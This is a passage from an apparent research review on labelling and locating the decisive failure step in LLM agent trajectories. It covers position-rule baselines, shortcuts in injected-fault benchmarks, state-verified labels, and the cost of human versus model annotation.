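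Broad causes are also safer to label than specific ones, especially if the log records them directly. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels for the cause of a failure predicted which change to the agent would fix it. The researchers derived the labels from logged errors, the evaluator's records and rules about the answer, and finalized them before looking at the effects of any change. An independent judge and an author's check of 200 labels supported most of them. The researchers excluded the one exception, a mathematics benchmark, from this analysis because the judge did not reproduce its labels.

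For failures labelled as execution errors, giving the agent more support, such as error feedback and a chance to retry, led to success in 33.5% of cases, compared with 18.4% for the best alternative that kept the same model. The label for procedural failures was less useful. The researchers expected written instructions to help most with these, but the advantage over other changes was only 3.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −5.7 to 14.5. Execution errors usually leave a message in the log, but skipped procedures may not.

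A model's list of errors is also a poor substitute for an outcome label. AdaMAST applied a list of failure types to 85 runs of a coding agent and found a median of three types in successful runs and four in failed ones. In another AdaMAST experiment, models had to check a run against each type on the list before predicting whether it had succeeded. This lowered their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures) by 0.13 to 0.24 on mathematics problems, because the models found real mistakes in the intermediate steps of successful runs and wrongly concluded that the runs had failed.

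## Whether labels can be predicted without diagnosing the failure

Suppose a dataset contains a thousand runs like the payment run, and the reader misreads the total at step 3 in every one. A rule that always outputs "step 3" would match every gold label without using the logs. The labels would all be correct, but a perfect score on this dataset would not show that a method can diagnose a failure.

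Researchers can test whether labels are predictable without diagnosis by giving a simple rule or classifier only part of the evidence, such as the positions of the steps, the names of the agents or the words of one step at a time. If it finds the gold label about as often as a capable language model does, the benchmark can reward guessing. That doesn't prove that the language model guessed or that the labels are wrong.

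### Guessing from the position of a step

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* applies this test to published datasets and to its own runs of τ-bench. The researchers tried three rules, which always name the first, middle or last step. They chose the best rule on a random half of the runs, scored it on the other half, and averaged the results over many such splits. On their own airline and retail runs, the scores were:

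| Agent and domain | Failed runs | Best position rule | Random step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, retail | 110 | 96.4% | 31% |
| Llama 8B, airline | 34 | 88% | 50% |
| Llama 70B, airline | 39 | 67% | 14% |
| Gemma 27B, airline | 27 | 40% | 11% |
| Qwen 7B, airline | 47 | 11% | 11% |

In the first three rows, always choosing the last step beat every method the researchers tested, including a GPT-4o judge, partly because some runs are short. In the second row, 14 of the 34 runs consist of a single action, so any rule gets them right.

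The main reason is how the researchers assigned the labels. If an agent changed the database in a way that ruled out success, they labelled that change. Otherwise, they labelled the step where the agent gave up, meaning where it handed the customer to a human or last used a tool. Most failures were of the second kind. In one, the agent looked up a customer's details and then handed the customer to a human without changing the reservation.

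Labelling an omission at the end of the run is defensible, and TraceElephant's formula does the same, but such a label is nearly useless for testing diagnosis and penalises a judge that looks for an earlier cause. When the researchers told Mistral-Small-24B to label an omission at the point of giving up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the Llama 8B airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the 70B runs. The logs were the same both times, so many of its earlier errors came from following a different labelling convention.

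### Whether success was still reachable

τ-bench scores a run by the final state of a database, which makes a stricter label possible. The researchers carried out the reference actions for each task on a fresh database to obtain the target state. They then went through each failed run and asked, after every step, whether the remaining reference actions could still produce that state. If the answer changed from yes to no, the run had a state-verified decisive step.

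In the payment run, this check would pick the transfer at step 9. If the team had stopped at step 8 and asked a human to take over, the check would find no decisive step.

The researchers ran it on 596 failures from a second, larger set of Llama 8B runs:

| Domain | Failures | With a verified step |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 154 | 56 (36.4%) |
| Retail | 442 | 10 (2.3%) |
| Both | 596 | 66 (11.1%) |

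In the other 530 failures, the database never reached a state that ruled out success. If a dataset requires one decisive step per failure, the labels for such runs have to follow some convention, and a position rule can gain accuracy by matching that convention.

The researchers also scored the position rules on 38 failures with a verified step. The best rule was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a random guess, and the verified steps fell on average 42% of the way through the run. This fits the explanation that the give-up convention produced the high scores, but the test is weak. The interval for the 44.2% is 28.9% to 60.5%, so the rule could still be well above chance. A random guess can reach 42.5% only if some runs have just one or two steps, and it is hard to tell the rules apart on runs that short.

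The check also defines "reachable" narrowly, because it considers only the reference actions. If an agent changed an unrelated booking by mistake, the check would count the error as fatal even if the agent could have changed it back. An agent can also make success unlikely without changing the database. In the coding run where none of 32 continuations succeeded after a harmless search, the files were still intact, so this kind of check would have found no problem at that step.

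The share of failures with a verified step also varies by model and task, so the 11% is not a general rate. On the same airline tasks, it ranged from 35% for one Llama 8B set to none of 30 for Mistral-24B. For GPT-4.1 on the newer τ²-bench, it was 63% in retail and 87% in telecoms. For a coding agent, the researchers applied the reference repair after each step, re-ran the software tests, and found that success became impossible in 7.6% of 198 failures. When they instead counted a run as lost once the reference patch no longer applied, the share rose to 52.4%. The paper also reports locating a decisive step in 120 of these 198 runs, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.6%.

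According to the paper, the position rules score highest where few failures have a verified step. This relationship is loose, since about 26% of failures had a verified step for both Llama 70B and Qwen 7B, but the best position rule scored 67% on one and 11% on the other. How often an agent keeps writing after its last tool call may matter as much, because the extra writing moves the give-up point away from the last step.

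### Position rules on human labels

A step's position predicts the human labels in Who&When less well. Always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time for the automatically assembled teams, and always naming the last step is right 12.1% of the time for Magentic-One. Six of the ten published results that the researchers checked clearly beat these rules, and the highest was 51.6%. The original study's best result on Magentic-One, 8.6%, was worse than always naming the last step.

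Always naming the second step is right 26.0% of the time for the automatically assembled teams. That is just above the original study's best result for those teams, 25.4%, which came from giving the judge the correct answer to the task. Three later systems beat this rule, with accuracies of 38% to 52%.

The researchers recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best position rule:

lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

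If the gold steps fell evenly along the runs, any position rule would be right with probability 1/n on a run of n steps, and the lift would be the gain over chance. A positive lift shows that a method used more than the positions in the chosen set of rules, but a method that reads the log carefully can still have a negative lift if one of the rules happens to fit the labelling convention. The measure can detect skill in practice. On ProcessBench, which asks for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, two language models had a positive lift on all four sets of problems, although two of the eight results were not statistically clear.

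Labels that are hard to guess by position can still be arbitrary. In TRAIL, 81% of the trajectories have more than one error span, so anyone who uses the dataset to test whether a method can identify a single failure step has to choose one of those spans as the label.

### Words that give an injected fault away

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tried other fragments of the evidence on three benchmarks that contain injected faults:

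| Benchmark | What the predictor received | Predictor | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, ALFAgent (311 runs) | Words of one step at a time | 100% | 58.8% |
| Who&When Pro, ALFAgent | Which steps contain reasoning | 99.7% | 58.8% |
| Who&When Pro, smolagents (3,276) | Reasoning of one step at a time | 95.2% | Not tested |
| Who&When Pro, video (916) | Position | 63.3% | 59.8% |
| AFTraj (163) | Words of one step at a time | 50.3% | 50.3% |
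| Aegis (600), partial credit | Agents' names | 49.2% | 50.0% |
| Aegis, exact set of agents | Agents' names | 1.5% | 20.7% |

The predictor for Aegis marked every agent as faulty. It tied with GPT-4.1 on micro-F1, which gives credit for each faulty agent found and deducts for false alarms. It almost never identified the exact set of faulty agents, so the tie came from the lenient score and is weak evidence of how predictable the labels were.

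ALFAgent plays text games in which it finds and moves household objects. *Who&When Pro* injects an error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, and in ALFAgent's runs the steps after the injection have no recorded reasoning. Choosing the last step with reasoning therefore identifies the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs.

The wording also identifies the faulty step. Of the 53 errors in which ALFAgent repeats itself, 46 begin with "Repetitive loop". But the classifier still found 98.4% of the faulty steps after Xu and Gao deleted such stock phrases and retrained it. The runs of smolagents, another agent system, contain reasoning almost to the end, and a classifier that scored each step separately still found 95.2% of their errors.

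Some of these steps may contain a mistake so obvious that a careful reader could spot it from the step alone. In one, the agent has to put a cellphone in a desk and argues that a CD will do instead. Xu and Gao acknowledge that their tests cannot distinguish an obvious mistake from a trace left by the injection.

They tested whether language models rely on the point where the reasoning stops by writing plausible reasoning for the later steps and leaving the error unchanged. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. They also tested two smaller models fine-tuned on ALFAgent's labels, each trained twice. These scored at least 99.7% on the original runs but lost between 31 and 99 points on the edited ones. The fine-tuned models had learned to depend on where the reasoning ended, even though nearly all the labels may have been correct. Anyone who trains a model on injected failures because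 they are plentiful takes the same risk.

### When the mix of failures decides the ranking

AFTraj (called AFTraj-2K in *ReCast*'s comparison) contains both injected and natural failures. Xu and Gao used a test in which a method receives a run one step at a time and must name the faulty step when it first raises an alarm. The word classifier uses only the current step. A second classifier, Probe, uses the internal activations of a language model that has read the run so far. Unlike the language-model judges, both classifiers were trained on other AFTraj runs.

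| Method | All (163) | Natural (55) | Injected (108) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 62.0% | 30.9% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.1% |
| Word classifier | 50.3% | 20.0% | 65.7% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 82 of the 163 errors, but only 36 of these were the same. If a share w of the failures is injected, the classifier's lead in percentage points is:

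17.6w − 34.5(1 − w)

This is zero when w is about 66%, the share in the test set. With equal numbers of injected and natural failures, GPT-4.1 would lead by about 8 points. First place in the table also depends on the mix, since Probe leads DeepSeek only when more than 63% of the failures are injected. The interval for that threshold runs from 38% to 92%, so we can't really tell from the test which of the two is better.

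The classifiers do better on injected failures than on natural ones, which could be because they recognise injection or because the two kinds of failure come from different mixes of tasks. Every coding failure in AFTraj is injected, while 46 of the 68 failures on agentic tasks are natural. On the agentic tasks alone, the word classifier's advantage on injected failures shrinks from 45.7 points to 12.5, and Probe's from 46.9 to 8.5. Neither remaining difference is statistically clear.

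Xu and Gao therefore ran a separate experiment on 468 agentic failures. One classifier used the words of each step, and the other used mainly its position, its length and the role of whoever produced it. The word-based classifier did much better on injected failures (64.2% against 44.6%) but slightly worse on natural ones (58.1% against 63.1%). This is better evidence that injected faults leave recognisable wording, because the kind of task is the same for both. It also shows that many natural labels can be predicted largely without the text. Language models helped to produce those labels, so the second classifier may partly have learned patterns in how the models label failures.

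A similar gap appears across datasets. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple model that scores each step separately, using the step's words, fragments of words and overlap with the task description. The model found the exact failure step in 90.9% of the text runs in Who&When Pro, where failures were injected, but in only 27.1% of TraceElephant's natural failures. Besides injection, differences in training data and run length probably contribute to this gap. The model had 6,257 labelled failures to learn from in Who&When Pro and 218 in TraceElephant, and the runs averaged 6 and 27 steps respectively.

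### Checking an injection for traces

In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their injected faults before using them as evidence. They started with 188 successful coding runs, in which each step that used a file was linked to the most recent earlier step that used the same file. Their first injection method either removed one of these links or redirected it to an older step, as if the agent had relied on an outdated version of the file. They then wrote a check that looked only for a missing or redirected link. It found the altered step in all 188 runs and raised no false alarms on the 188 originals.

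The labels are right about which step the researchers altered. But a method can find that step without understanding why an outdated file matters, so Zhao and colleagues do not treat scores on these runs as evidence of diagnostic skill. They require an injected fault to meet five conditions:

- It corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
- No check based only on how the researchers built the data finds it trivially.
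- Runs with and without the fault remain similar overall.
- The label does not depend on any detection method.
- People confirm that the altered step is a real fault.

Zhao and colleagues' second method replaced a value in a tool call and rebuilt the links from the altered record. On 614 τ-bench runs, six checks for traces of the editing, such as an unusual format or position, all scored close to chance. These scores are reassuring only if the checks can detect such traces, so the team planted known traces to test them. They could show that three of the six checks detected the planted traces, but not the other three. Because of this, and because nobody had yet confirmed that the faults were realistic, they did not approve the data.

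Ordinary data collection can also leave traces that reveal the labels. Another task in *CatchBench* is to identify which of an agent's tools it does not need. In one of the task's six sources, the needed tool always came first in the list. A rule that kept the first tool and flagged the rest therefore found all 510 unneeded tools and flagged no needed ones. Shuffling each list would have removed this shortcut.

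### What a benchmark should report

Position rules take very little work to test, because they need only the lengths of the runs and the gold step numbers. A benchmark should publish scores for the first, middle and last step, the best fixed step number and a random guess. Duan and colleagues already compare their method with most of these. For injected failures, a classifier that scores one step at a time is also worth including, since testing position rules alone would not have revealed the problem in ALFAgent, where guessing one of the last two steps was right in only 2 of 311 runs.

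Researchers should report scores for injected and natural failures separately, ideally for the same kinds of task and runs of similar length. A combined score depends on how many failures of each kind they collected, and developers who want to diagnose their own agents' mistakes mostly need the score for natural failures.

Annotators should also be able to answer "no single decisive step". The sets of steps that In and colleagues propose help when several steps contributed to a failure, but they don't cover runs in which the agent simply stopped. The instructions need to define this answer, because an annotator might give it when success was still possible at the end, when the chance of success fell gradually, or when several independent errors were each enough to cause the failure, and a developer would respond differently to each case.

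This new label could also be predicted without diagnosing the failure. A method that always answered "none" would be right on 89% of the 596 τ-bench failures, and on 98% of those in retail. A benchmark therefore needs one score for recognising runs without a decisive step and another for locating the step in the remaining runs. Cohen's κ would suit the first score.

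## What labelling a trajectory costs

People who label failures by hand usually spend between 20 minutes and two hours on each trajectory. Published figures are hard to compare because some count one labeller's time and others count the total for all labellers. The table converts them to person-minutes, so if three people each spend ten minutes on a trajectory, it lists 30.

| Dataset | Work counted | Person-minutes per trajectory | Length of a trajectory |
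|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL, GAIA | One annotator marks every error | 30 | 8 spans on average |
| TRAIL, GAIA | The same, plus four rounds of checking | 110 | 8 spans on average |
| TRAIL, SWE-bench | One annotator marks every error | 40 | 33 spans on average |
| TRAIL, SWE-bench | The same, plus four rounds of checking | 120 | 33 spans on average |
| Who&When | Naming the agent and the step | 27.5 | Up to 10 steps, or 5 to 130 for Magentic-One |
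| MAST, first reading | Six experts look for kinds of failure | Over 48 | Over 15,000 lines on average |
| MAST, agreement rounds | Settling disagreements only | 40 or more | Over 15,000 lines on average |
| Counsel, customer service | Reviewing errors that models flagged | 20 | More steps than in data analysis |
| Counsel, data analysis | Reviewing errors that models flagged | 30 | Fewer but longer steps |

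Three experts spent 84.3 hours labelling 184 logs for Who&When (30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours individually). They started with equal shares of the logs, and the slowest took a third longer than the fastest.

For MAST, Cemri and colleagues report over 20 hours of work per expert for 150 trajectories. At 20 hours each, six experts worked 120 hours in total, or 48 minutes per trajectory. If all six read every log, each spent only about eight minutes on it. Reading 15,000 lines in even 48 minutes means covering five lines a second, so the experts must have skimmed. Settling disagreements over 15 trajectories then took about ten hours, or 40 minutes per trajectory. If all three annotators met for the full ten hours, each trajectory took 120 person-minutes.

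The first pass over the whole TRAIL dataset took about 80 hours. Four 20-minute checks of every trajectory would add nearly 200 more, but it is unclear whether every trajectory received them, since the published revision rates cover only 63. Pisupati and colleagues cite TRAIL for the claim that annotators need about two hours for a coding trajectory, but that is the combined time of five people, of which the annotator's share was 40 minutes.

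### Estimates in dollars

Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *MAADBENCH*, compare the cost of several datasets at an assumed wage of $20 an hour.

| Dataset | Estimated cost per trajectory | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | $38 | Assumes four checks of every trajectory |
| Who&When | $9.20 | Describes the time per log incorrectly |
| MAST | Over $1 | Leaves out human work |
| AgenTracer | No figure | Counts only calls to a language model |
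| MAADBench | About $0 | Leaves out building the environment |

TRAIL appears to cost four times as much as Who&When, mostly because of the checks. At $20 an hour, TRAIL's first pass would cost about $12 per trajectory. TRAIL actually paid $12.66 per trajectory, or between $19 and $25 an hour, which covered the annotator but apparently not the machine-learning researchers who did the checking.

The three experts who labelled the Who&When logs divided them among themselves and spent a combined 27.5 minutes on each log. Ma and colleagues write instead that all three independently labelled every log and spent 27.5 minutes each on it, which the Who&When paper does not support. The estimate of $9.20 is still right because it counts the 27.5 minutes only once. If three people had each spent that long, the cost would have been $27.50.

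The MAST estimate is based on the o1 annotator's average cost of $1.80. Ma and colleagues note that the human effort behind the labels is not reported separately. The MAST paper does report the hours spent on the first reading and on the disagreements, but not the time spent labelling the trajectories in the agreement rounds.

All the estimates for human work scale with the wage. An hourly wage of $20 would be very low for Counsel's annotators, who each had more than ten years of experience in data science. At $100 an hour, a Who&When label would cost about $46.

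MAADBench requires almost no labelling effort because its tasks have known answers. Teams of agents solve escape rooms in which each action is a small task, such as doing a calculation or choosing which puzzle to solve first. Software labelled 5,200 trajectories by comparing every action with its known answer. The errors are the agents' own, which is an advantage over fault injection. But the labels only record whether each action was right. Depending on the model, between 8% and 30% of the failed actions occurred in puzzles that the agents solved anyway, so the labels identify erroneous steps but not the decisive one. The approach also can't label logs of ordinary work, where nobody knows the right answer to each step in advance.

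### Where the time goes

Annotators first have to read the trajectory, which can take hours. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a dataset of failures by web-research agents, a failed trajectory averages 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is very roughly 49,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read at 250 words a minute, so an annotator who finishes in half an hour has skipped most of the log. TRAIL's raw files are even longer, averaging 287,000 tokens for GAIA and 617,000 for SWE-bench, with a maximum of 7.5 million, although much of this is probably formatting and repeated text.

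Checking sources outside the log adds to labelling time. When an agent failed to find something online, the Who&When experts had to go through its browsing history and visit the websites to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. TRAIL's annotators saved this time by working only from the log. A first label took a similar amount of time per trajectory in both datasets, but TRAIL's annotators marked several errors in each log, while the Who&When experts looked for one error and checked more of the evidence.

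The annotator also has to track what information each agent had. In the payment run, the annotator can blame the checker only after confirming that it could open the invoice and that nobody had corrected the total since step 3. This is easy in a 12-step log but much harder when there are 130 steps. Zhang, Yin and colleagues included only 30 randomly chosen GAIA tasks for Magentic-One and left out the rest because the long logs were too complex to annotate. Including those logs would probably have raised the average of 27.5 minutes.

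Resolving disputes can take as long as labelling. The MAST discussions alone took at least 40 minutes per trajectory, as much as a first pass over a TRAIL coding run, and each additional person in a discussion adds to the person-hours. Dropping disputed runs from a dataset doesn't recover the time spent labelling them. For TrajErrBench's coding runs, Qi and colleagues collected three labels for each of 110 trajectories and kept 86 trajectories, which is 3.8 readings for every label they released.

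The per-trajectory figures mostly exclude recruitment and training. In and colleagues hired three annotators through the freelancing website Upwork, after interviewing candidates and having them label several test logs. All three then judged every step of 289 logs and explained each failure and what the agent should have done instead. If each reading took as long as a Who&When label, the work took about 400 hours.

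Even outcome labels can take a lot of work when no automatic test exists. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge computer-use agents, needed about 800 hours of human labour for pass-or-fail verdicts. Three people labelled each trajectory, and further reviews followed, including a second check of the hardest cases.

### What injection, replay and judges cost instead

Fault injection requires computing and programming instead of reading trajectories. Someone has to build software that can restore a run and alter one step, and the agents must first succeed at the task. Many altered runs are then thrown away because they don't fail. In the VERSE experiments, 35.7% of injected faults made the run fail, so each usable failure took almost three attempts on average. Faults in the agent's context caused a failure only 6.7% of the time, or about once in 15 attempts.

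Replay can be far more expensive. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* used 15,576 continuations to measure 47 failed runs, or 331 per run, after 1,200 ordinary runs to find suitable failures. The ordinary runs averaged 61 steps. If a continuation took 30 steps, measuring one failure required about 10,000 calls to the agent's model. At one cent per call, that would be $100, more than ten times the estimate for a Who&When label. The result shows the agent's chances of success along the whole run, which is much more information than a single step number. Testing one suspected step, as in ReplayRCA, takes only ten re-runs, five with the step corrected and five without.

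Some of the effort is also wasted. The researchers could rebuild only 70 of the 94 trajectories they tried, because the others printed values that changed from run to run. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) notes that replay needs isolation or a reproducible emulator for tasks that use live services or involve irreversible actions. The work of building an emulator is easier to justify for ten thousand trajectories than for ten.

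An LLM judge is usually the cheapest option. The MAST annotator's average cost per trajectory ranged from $0.37 for AppWorld to $4.14 for OpenManus. Multiplying each system's average by its number of trajectories gives a total of about $2,900 for all 1,642. At 48 minutes per trajectory, people would have needed about 1,300 hours, which would cost about $26,000 at $20 an hour.

The prompt matters as well as the length of the log. On the Magentic-One logs in Who&When, Zhang, Yin and colleagues compared four ways of using GPT-4o:

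| Method | Tokens per log | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 17,106 | 4.4% |
| Repeatedly choosing half of the log | 34,659 | 6.9% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 7.9% |
| Whole log for the agent, then step by step | 149,177 | 12.3% |

The last method used almost nine times as many tokens as the first and found the right step almost three times as often. At $2 per million tokens, it would still cost only about 30 cents per log, so price is less of an obstacle than accuracy. However, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) had a separate instance of Claude read each trajectory in full and fill in a detailed record, and its budget covered only 96 records instead of the whole collection.

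The price of an LLM judge also excludes the cost of having people check its labels. Reviewing 50 trajectories at 30 minutes each takes 25 hours and costs $500 at the same wage. That money would pay for o1 to label about 280 more trajectories, but the review is needed to know how reliable the labels are.

### Reducing the work

Software can remove some of the preparation. Researchers often build a new annotation tool for each study, and Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues designed Annotrace to replace these tools. It reads six log formats and turns each run into a nested list of steps, with tool calls listed under the agent that made them. The annotator writes the questions and can make one depend on another, for example by asking what went wrong only if the error was critical. A language model can read ten sample runs and propose the first set of questions, then draft answers. The software records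 whether each answer came from a person or a model and prevents drafts from overwriting a person's decision.

On 40 runs from an earlier project, Annotrace recovered all 235 units that researchers had previously separated by hand. It drafts answers for a run in three to five seconds, and each call to the model costs a fraction of a cent. Two models gave the same answer 91% of the time, but on only 22 questions. Huang and colleagues do not measure how much time the tool saves a human annotator, which a team deciding whether to adopt it would most want to know.

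Model drafts may save less time than they seem to, because someone still has to read the log. *Failure as a Process* considered labelling more than 63,000 steps by hand alone too expensive, so it used drafts from Claude, but two people still read every failed trajectory in full, for a total of 2,368 readings. Counsel's annotators judged only the errors that models had flagged, but still needed 20 to 30 minutes per trajectory. The Who&When experts took about as long to label one from scratch, though they worked on different runs.

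Drafts can also anchor annotators, who may keep a label they would not have chosen themselves. *SearchAuditor* let annotators move, relabel or discard anything that Claude Opus 4.6 proposed, and did not include that model among the auditors it scored. But only one person labelled each case, so there are no second labels to help check how often the drafts swayed annotators. Timing annotators with and without drafts on a random tenth of the runs would show how much time the drafts save.

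A simpler way to reduce the work is to assign related runs to the same person. In *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, each annotator received all the runs of a task, from 15 combinations of model and agent. The annotator had to learn the specification and the reference solution only once, and could then work backwards from the failing test in each run. But one misunderstanding of the task can affect all 15 labels, so a second person should check at least one run of every task.

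Teams can also double-label only a sample. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students labelled runs of computer-use agents. For three of the agents, a second student independently labelled 30% of the runs, and a third settled disagreements. This takes 1.3 readings per trajectory, plus any needed to settle disagreements, compared with two or three if every annotator labels every run. Agreement on whether the agent had completed the task was fairly high (κ = 0.77 to 0.88), but a team that needs root-cause steps should also measure agreement on those, which are much harder to agree on.

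### Spending 100 hours

Suppose a team has 100 hours to label decisive steps and each reading takes 30 minutes. With m annotators per trajectory and d person-minutes of discussion, the number of trajectories it can label is:

n = 6,000 / (30m + d)

In the first design, one person labels each trajectory without discussion, so the team gets 200 labels. In the second, three people label each trajectory and discuss it for ten minutes. Each trajectory takes 90 + 30 = 120 person-minutes, so the team gets 50 labels.

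To compare their quality, suppose each run has one correct step to label, each annotator finds it 70% of the time, and annotators make mistakes independently and rarely choose the same wrong step. At least two of three annotators are then right in 78% of runs, and exactly one is right in another 19%. If the discussion settles on that person's answer half the time, about 88% of the final labels are correct.

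| | One annotator | Three annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 200 | 50 |
| Correct labels | 140 | 44 |
| Wrong labels | 60 | 6 |
| Measured score of a method that is right 40% of the time | 28% ± 6 | 35% ± 13 |
| Chance that it outscores a method that is right 30% of the time | About 95% | About 80% |

The scores assume that a method never matches a wrong label. Both designs make the method look worse than it is, the first by 12 points and the second by five. The first also gives a misleadingly narrow interval, from 22% to 34%, which excludes the true value of 40%. More trajectories would narrow the interval further without correcting the 12-point error.

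The first design is better, however, for ranking two methods. Wrong labels lower both scores, and the larger sample makes it easier to see which is higher. But if one method tended to repeat the annotators' mistakes, a larger sample would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The first design is probably also better for training a model.

The second design is better for estimating a method's true accuracy or studying individual failures. Unlike the first, it also shows how often annotators disagree. The extra annotators help less when the task is easy. If each person were right 90% of the time, as might be true of short customer-service runs, three annotators and a discussion would raise accuracy only to about 98%, while reducing the number of labelled trajectories by three quarters.

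For most teams, a mixture of single and double labelling is probably best. They could label 140 trajectories once and give 42 of them a second label, which takes 91 hours. At 70% accuracy, the two annotators would disagree on about 21 of the 42, and the remaining nine hours would give a third person about 25 minutes for each disagreement. The team would keep most of the larger sample and estimate the rate of agreement to within about 15 percentage points. Checking agreement after the first 20 double-labelled runs would leave time to rewrite the instructions if it were very low.
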